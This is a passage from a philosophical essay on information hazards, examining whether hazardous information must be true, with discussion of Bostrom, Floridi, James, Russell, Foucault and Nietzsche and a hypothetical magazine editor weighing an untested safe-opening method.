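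People can also fear information itself, as some of those who declined the free test for a cancer gene may have done. In *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*, Goswami, Hartz and colleagues (2025) studied people who decline to learn their results although they have already given researchers the necessary samples and scans. According to Neuroscience News' *Want to Know Your Alzheimer’s Risk?*, many volunteers say they want to know their risk and then change their minds, and one major reason is that no treatment can prevent the disease. Some said in interviews that an effective new treatment might make them reconsider.

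Avoiding a medical test isn't necessarily irrational. Good's theorem gives a person no reason to take the test if no result would change what she does, and even a small amount of expected distress is then a reason not to. Once a treatment exists, the result can affect a decision, and the same distress may be worth enduring. A person can easily fear both a treatable disease, which gives her a reason to take the test, and the news, which gives her a reason to avoid it. If she avoids the test, she may miss the chance of early treatment and so be harmed by her ignorance.

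The trials can't show whether people who refuse to learn their results are wrong to expect distress. The volunteers who learned theirs mostly coped well, but that group didn't include anyone who refused. A woman who says she would lie awake every night may be right about herself.

Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, compared how American adults expected others to react to controversial findings from behavioural science with the reactions people reported. Participants consistently expected more harmful reactions and fewer helpful ones than others reported, even when accurate predictions could earn them money. Those who overestimated the harm more also tended to support censoring research more.

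The study gives good reason to distrust a confident guess that the public can't handle some finding. But it measured what people said they would do, and few people will admit in a survey that a finding would make them treat others worse. The kind of harm predicted also matters. The number of people who react badly may be a fair guide to the damage when a finding could lead people to discriminate, but a finding that explains how to make a poison may be too dangerous even if only one reader in a million would misuse it.

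## How much the analysis depends on objective truth

Someone who thinks a recipe for poison is too dangerous to publish assumes that the recipe could be correct. Bostrom states this kind of assumption near the start of his paper. He sets aside sceptical doubts about knowledge and postmodernist criticism of objective truth, and adopts without argument the common-sense view that truths exist and that "we humans sometimes manage to know some of these truths".

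The assumption is modest. It does not require a theory of what truth is, or that human knowledge be certain or complete, or that people could discover every truth. It also leaves open whether there are moral truths, although the paper sometimes relies on moral judgments. For example, it does not count a criminal's rightful arrest as a risk.

The analysis depends little on knowledge, because the definition of an information hazard requires information to be true but doesn't require anyone to know it. Suppose a burglar has to slip past a guard at exactly three o'clock. His watch stopped twelve hours ago but happens to show the right time when he checks it, so he gets in and steals the owner's money. Floridi (2011), in *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth*, uses a watch like this, an example from Bertrand Russell, to show that someone can have the information that it is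 three o'clock without knowing it. So a sceptic who denies that anyone knows anything can still accept most of Bostrom's list, provided she grants that some beliefs are true. She would have to give up only the hazards that consist in knowledge, such as a stranger's knowing about a woman's love affair.

The requirement that hazardous information be true matters more, but someone can drop it and still think it true that spreading the information is risky. Giving up objective truth altogether would affect both the claim that the information is true and the claim that spreading it is risky.

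### Whether information has to be true

Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, argues that false information is, strictly speaking, not information. He defines information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. Philosophers call the claim that information must be truthful the veridicality thesis. Floridi says "truthful" instead of "true" so that the definition covers maps as well as sentences. In his later paper, he compares false information to a false friend, who isn't a friend.

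Floridi argues that false information is not information by testing whether a phrase splits into two separate claims. "Male constable" splits, because a male constable is male and is a constable. "False constable" doesn't, because a false constable isn't a constable. "False proposition" does split, because what the sentence "the earth has two moons" expresses is a proposition and is false. But Floridi denies that the sentence both gives information about the number of the earth's moons and is false, so in his view "false information" doesn't split.

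Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, reply that Floridi's denial assumes what he is trying to prove. They think the sentence is both information and false, just as false testimony is still testimony. Lundgren adds that "false alarm", one of Floridi's own examples, doesn't work as he says. If a fire alarm rings when there is no fire, the right answer to "Did the alarm go off?" is still yes.

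Floridi also argues from the loss of information. Suppose somebody inserts "not" into every sentence of a chemistry book, so that "water is H₂O" becomes "water is not H₂O". The book seems to have lost information, but if falsehoods count as information, it apparently contains as much as before. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that the amount hasn't changed, but point out that readers care about which information a book contains and how good it is. Replacing the chemistry with an equal number of truths about biology would also leave the amount unchanged, and a chemist would still have lost what she needed.

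Their own case rests on how scientists use the word "information". Psychologists say that the mind processes information even when it gets things wrong. One of the cited studies found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to believe false information. If the veridicality thesis were correct, psychologists would have to say that the mind processes information when a person is right and something else when she is wrong. Computer scientists would have a similar problem, because they count a computer's instructions as information, and an instruction is neither true nor false.

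Scarantino and Piccinini also discuss signals that nobody needs to interpret, such as a doorbell. Suppose 95 of every 100 rings come from visitors and five from children who run away. Every ring makes it more likely that a visitor is at the door, so they conclude that even the children's rings carry information about a visitor. But they concede that a ring carries the information *that* a visitor is there only if one is, so they accept part of what Floridi says.

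Lundgren proposes a compromise in which information doesn't have to be true, but only true information is informative. If two witnesses contradict each other in court, the veridicality thesis implies that the jurors have to work out which testimony is information. It is more natural to say that both are information and one is false, though only the true one informs the jury. Similarly, a weather forecast is information when it is made, even if it turns out to be wrong.

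The compromise also deals with a puzzle about contradictions. In the 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by how improbable it is. "We have a meeting next Wednesday at seven" is less probable than "we have a meeting next week", and it gives more detail. But a contradiction has a probability of zero, so by this measure it contains the most information. Floridi avoids this result by denying that contradictions are information. Lundgren can say that they are information but inform nobody.

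Not everyone accepts the distinction between being informative and being information. In *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, de Medeiros (2026) finds no consensus in the debate and uses "informative" more broadly than Lundgren, so that a false statement can qualify. For example, the ideal gas model is false of every actual gas but gives good predictions, and nobody can separate a true part of it from a false part. Floridi calculates informativeness as 1 − d², where d is how far a statement is from the most accurate description of a situation and is negative for false statements. A true statement with d = 0.5 and a false one with d = −0.5 both score 0.75, but Floridi counts only the true one as information.

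In an example of Floridi's, two guests are coming to dinner. A cook who is told to expect three is better prepared than one who is told, truthfully, to expect fewer than a thousand. Floridi agrees that the false statement is more useful, but he still doesn't call it information.

Much of this dispute is about what to call "information". Søe, in *A Floridian dilemma*, suggests using two words, one for meaningful content in general and another for the part of it that is truthful. Both sides accept that both things exist, so they would then disagree only about which one to call "information". That choice still matters when someone uses a true statement to deceive. A policeman asks a bank robber, whom he doesn't recognise, whether he knows where the robber is, and the man answers, "He is not far away." Floridi's definition counts this true but deceptive answer as information while excluding an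 equally misleading lie, and Søe finds this unacceptable.

Definitions of "information hazard" vary too. In *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, El Mawas uses the term for anything that works through content to undermine people's efforts to reach the truth or avoid falsehood. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's meaning.

| Message | Information for Floridi? | Information for Scarantino and Piccinini? | Hazard for Bostrom? | Hazard for El Mawas? |
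|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar hears the correct code to a safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A burglar hears a wrong code and believes it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ship's owners read that the captain was sober today | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Bostrom dropped the word "true" from his definition, it would still cover every hazard on his list, but it would also cover the bluffing blackmailer and the false rumour of bribery. The term would no longer single out the cases he wanted to draw attention to, in which true information does harm. We would also still need to say that only one code was right to explain why one burglar left with the savings and the other left with nothing.

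### An article that nobody has checked

The requirement of truth is hardest to apply when someone has to act before she knows whether a claim is true. Suppose the editor of a locksmiths' magazine receives an article that describes a quick but untested way to open a popular safe. The article is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense if the method works but not if it fails, even though burglars who believed it might still break into buildings to try it.

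Convergence Analysis calls information a "potential information hazard" when it is uncertain whether the information could do harm. The editor can easily see how the article would cause harm if it were right, but she is uncertain whether it is right. It seems reasonable to extend the phrase to her case, since both kinds of uncertainty affect how much harm she should expect.

Suppose she thinks the method has a 30 per cent chance of working, and that publishing a method that works would lead to about 50 thefts before the manufacturer could change the lock. She should then expect

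0.3 × 50 = 15 thefts.

This is enough to start weighing the risk against the benefits of publication, without first deciding whether the article is "information". She could also have someone test the method. She would then expect either 50 thefts or none, and could hold the article back if the method worked. But if she printed the article, a note saying that the magazine had tried the method successfully would add to the danger, because burglars who might have doubted the author would believe the magazine.

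A later post for Convergence Analysis lists options for someone in the editor's position, such as sharing information only with people who can develop defences against it. She could send the article to the manufacturer and wait, which would be sensible whether or not the method turned out to work.

### Truth without a theory of truth

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard requires the information to be true, but we can restate it without the word "true" if we adopt the deflationary view that calling a proposition true adds nothing to asserting it. An information hazard is then a risk that arises from spreading the information that p, where p. For example, if telling a burglar that the code is 4719 creates a risk, and the code is 4719, that risk is an information hazard.

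Sometimes the word "true" is hard to avoid. An official who hasn't read a secret file might say, "Everything in this file is true, and some of it would get people killed." He can't drop the word and assert the file's contents instead, because he doesn't know them. Explaining why the burglar succeeds raised the same problem of whether deflationists can account for such general statements without a richer notion of truth. We can explain why this particular file is dangerous without solving it.

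Floridi suggests that deflationists may be right about the words "it is true that" and still fail to explain truthfulness. In his view, these words add nothing to a piece of information because information is already truthful. If so, deflationists have overlooked something about information, but they can still describe the same hazards.

Floridi also says that any of the major theories of truth could in principle explain what it is for information to be true, though he prefers his own. He treats a piece of information as a question together with its answer. Roughly, the answer is correct if it gives people a model through which they can find out about the thing itself, as a good street map lets a visitor find the station. This standard distinguishes a correct code to a safe from a wrong one. Theories that connect truth with usefulness or power matter more to the analysis, because they might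 change which statements count as true.

### William James and the usefulness of belief

The philosopher William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that the true is "whatever proves itself to be good in the way of belief". Taken by itself, this definition seems to rule out harmful truths, because a belief that does more harm than good isn't good in the way of belief and so isn't true.

Applied this simply, the idea has strange results. The dying mother in Bostrom's example will despair if she believes that her son is dead, so the belief isn't true for her, but it is true for the army, which needs to stop paying him. "Good in the way of belief" also leaves open whose good counts. A burglar's belief in the correct code to a safe is good for him but bad for the owner. If everybody's good counted, the code might stop being true when a burglar learned it, even though it would still open the safe.

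James didn't apply it that way. Later in the book he wrote that a true belief is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because a belief that fits all of a person's experience so far may not fit what comes next. He also thought a comforting belief has to hold up against the person's other beliefs. Some philosophers of his time believed in the Absolute, a single mind that contains everything. James thought this belief did people some good, because it allowed them an occasional holiday from moral worry. He rejected it anyway, because it conflicted with other things he believed.

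Above all, James thinks that true beliefs guide people successfully through the world. He describes a man lost in the woods who finds what looks like a cow path. The man thinks there must be a house at the end, follows the path and saves himself. His thought is useful because the house is useful to him. In a 1908 reply to his critics, James said he had always held that a satisfying belief is not true unless it also leads people to reality.

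With these qualifications, true beliefs can again be harmful. If the mother wrote to her son's regiment, the answer would confirm that he was dead. The belief that he is dead is therefore true, and it makes her last days miserable. Harry's belief that his plane leaves at eight is true because acting on it would get him to the gate on time, even though the plane then crashes. On this account, a harmful truth is a belief that would stand up to experience and that hurts somebody. James himself seems to allow for such beliefs. He says that if true ideas did people no good, or if knowing them were disadvantageous, people would have a duty to avoid the truth. That makes sense only if a true idea could conceivably be bad to believe.

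Russell attacked the simple version, which he thought James's words implied. In a 1908 essay on James, he argued that it is often easier to find out whether a belief is true than whether it is beneficial. For example, it is easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing so has done more good than harm. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he complained that on James's principles "Santa Claus exists" could be true although Santa Claus does not exist. This objection works against anyone who appeals to usefulness alone, but it is unfair to James insofar as he also required true beliefs to agree with reality, since a child who waited up for Santa Claus would not see him.

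Judging beliefs only by their usefulness would be a particularly bad way to identify hazards. To decide whether to publish, the editor has to predict correctly what burglars would do with the article. Suppose she would find it comforting to believe that no burglars read her magazine, and she would never hear about the thefts. The belief might then be good for her, but it would lead her to print an article that got people robbed.

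Russell also worried about the political effects of pragmatism. In a second essay, in 1909, he argued that if there is a truth independent of the people in a dispute, they can in principle settle the dispute peacefully by appealing to that truth. If the only test is whose belief succeeds, he argued, they can settle it only by force.

### Truth and power

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault is the writer most often associated with the view that claims to truth express power. In an interview published in English as *Truth and Power*, he said that truth is "a thing of this world" and that people produce it under many kinds of constraint. He argued that each society has a regime of truth, which includes the kinds of statement it accepts as true, its methods for telling true statements from false ones, and the people whose job is to say which are which. He thought that in modern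 Western societies those people speak in the style of science, and that a few large institutions, such as universities, armies and the media, largely control what they produce.

*Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault's history of the prison, describes how prisons, schools and hospitals examine people, rank them and keep files on them. Foucault argued that these institutions create categories of people, such as "the delinquent", as well as recording facts, and that the knowledge they collect helps them to control the people in those categories.

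Foucault gave an example in a 1978 essay on the idea of the dangerous individual. In the 1820s Henriette Cornier, a servant in Paris, persuaded a neighbour to leave a small daughter with her, then cut off the child's head for no apparent reason. Psychiatrists explained such crimes as "homicidal monomania", an illness that might have no symptom except the crime. Foucault argued that they were so interested in these rare cases partly because the diagnosis gave them a role in the courts. If somebody who seemed sane could be so dangerous, only an expert could detect the danger. Psychiatrists kept their role in the courts after they abandoned the diagnosis.

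Someone could say the same about information hazards. An expert who calls a finding too dangerous to publish also claims the authority to decide who may read it. A blunt version of the view is that people call information a "hazard" when it threatens their power. Some of Bostrom's cases fit this view. The doctors who wouldn't sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife endangered only the regime, and the British government had its own reasons for trying to ban *Spycatcher*.

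Many other hazards, such as a football result or the letter to the dying mother, threaten nobody's power. Counting the mother's peace of mind as power would stretch the word to cover anything a person can lose, and the claim would then mean only that hazards threaten something. The blunt version also doesn't distinguish a true report that a minister takes bribes from a false one, since either might bring him down. Although it can describe threatening messages, it leaves out the harm that true information does because it is true.

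Foucault distinguished what is true from what institutions accept as true. In his 1970 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, he discussed Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity in peas other biologists ignored for decades. Foucault said that Mendel spoke the truth but was not "within the true" of the biology of his time. In the same lecture, he denied that the division between true and false propositions is arbitrary when viewed from inside a science. In a 1984 interview, he called people simple-minded if they said that he thought truth did not exist.

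In lectures at Berkeley in 1983, he also discussed the ancient Greek idea of *parrhesia*, or frank speech, in which someone risks punishment by telling a more powerful person an unwelcome truth. This is a clear case of a truth that can harm the person who states it, and a description of it has to mention both truth and power.

### Nietzsche on dangerous truths

Foucault learned much from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who was suspicious of people's motives for seeking the truth. Bostrom cites Nietzsche's warning that too much history can sap people's appetite for life, but section 39 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) bears more directly on harmful truths. Nietzsche says there that something might be true even if it were harmful and dangerous in the highest degree. He suggests that complete knowledge of existence might destroy a person, and that one could measure the strength of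 a mind by how much truth it could bear before needing the truth diluted or sweetened.

Earlier in the section, Nietzsche remarks that hardly anyone thinks a doctrine is true just because it makes people happy or virtuous, but people more easily forget that it isn't false just because it makes them unhappy or wicked. He is warning against treating the effects of a belief as evidence about its truth, the mistake Russell accused James of making.

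Nietzsche's remark about dangerous truths makes sense only if a proposition can be true no matter how much it hurts or who wants it to be false. If "true" meant "accepted by powerful people", a ruling group could make an unbearable truth false by refusing to accept it, and nobody would need the strength to bear it. Some of Nietzsche's other writing is hard to reconcile with this. An early essay he left unpublished describes truths as illusions that people have forgotten are illusions. But someone who thinks there are only illusions can't consistently warn that the truth might be fatal.

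### The right combination

A realist can reply to the blunt view with the example of the safe. Suppose the government announces that the code is 4716, children learn this at school, and courts fine anyone who disagrees. If the lock is set to 4719, entering 4716 still won't open the door. The government could send a locksmith to reset the lock, but it can't change the code by making everyone believe a different number.

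Critics of power need this kind of truth as much as the owner of the safe does. Suppose officials say a leaked document endangers soldiers, and a journalist thinks they only want to avoid embarrassment. She is claiming that the document wouldn't get anyone killed. If claims about danger were only expressions of power, hers would be no better than theirs. Foucault's essay also relies on facts about what Cornier did and what psychiatrists said about her.

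The safe is a favourable example for the realist, because a lock works the same way whatever people think of it. Social facts can depend on what people think. If everybody stopped accepting a banknote, it would stop being money, and an institution that treats a boy as a delinquent for years may help to turn him into one. Even so, the boy has either committed crimes or he hasn't. The claim that the institution helped to cause them is also true or false, and Foucault's criticism matters because it might be true.

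### Who is harmed, and who decides

The critic still has a good point about harm, because whether opening a safe harms somebody may depend on politics, even though whether the code works does not. Suppose the savings belong to a landlord who has cheated his tenants, and a tenant opens the safe to take back what he owes her. People can agree that the code worked and on how much money the landlord lost, but still disagree about whether she robbed him or collected a debt, and so about whether the person who told her the code did something dangerous.

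Bostrom's account allows for this kind of disagreement because it doesn't count rightful harm as a risk. El Mawas finds a similar problem in the report that popularised the word "malinformation". The report mentions harm 21 times without defining it. One of its examples is a false story that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. Someone who spread the story might have thought she was saving France from a bad president, and she would then call it a benefit, based on her values.

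One of Bostrom's examples forces us to ask whose interests count. A government builds a huge database about its citizens. Officials may see a leak as the main danger. A privacy advocate may worry more that the database will work as intended, because it will help the state watch people and, if a later government is less trustworthy, act against those it considers disloyal. The two sides can agree about what the database contains and what it can do.

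Much can also depend on who decides what to do about a suspected hazard, as the discussion under the later Convergence Analysis post shows. One comment quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who advises a person with a potentially dangerous idea to consult three trusted people first, then gradually consult more. This is more careful than publishing immediately, but the person with the idea chooses the first three, and people usually trust those who think as they do.

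Another commenter goes much further, suggesting that if a hazard will last a long time, one might construct an ideology under which hardly anybody would notice the dangerous information or have the words to express it. The commenter adds that this wouldn't look like a conspiracy from the inside. The information might be true and the danger real, but people living under the ideology would have no way to check either.
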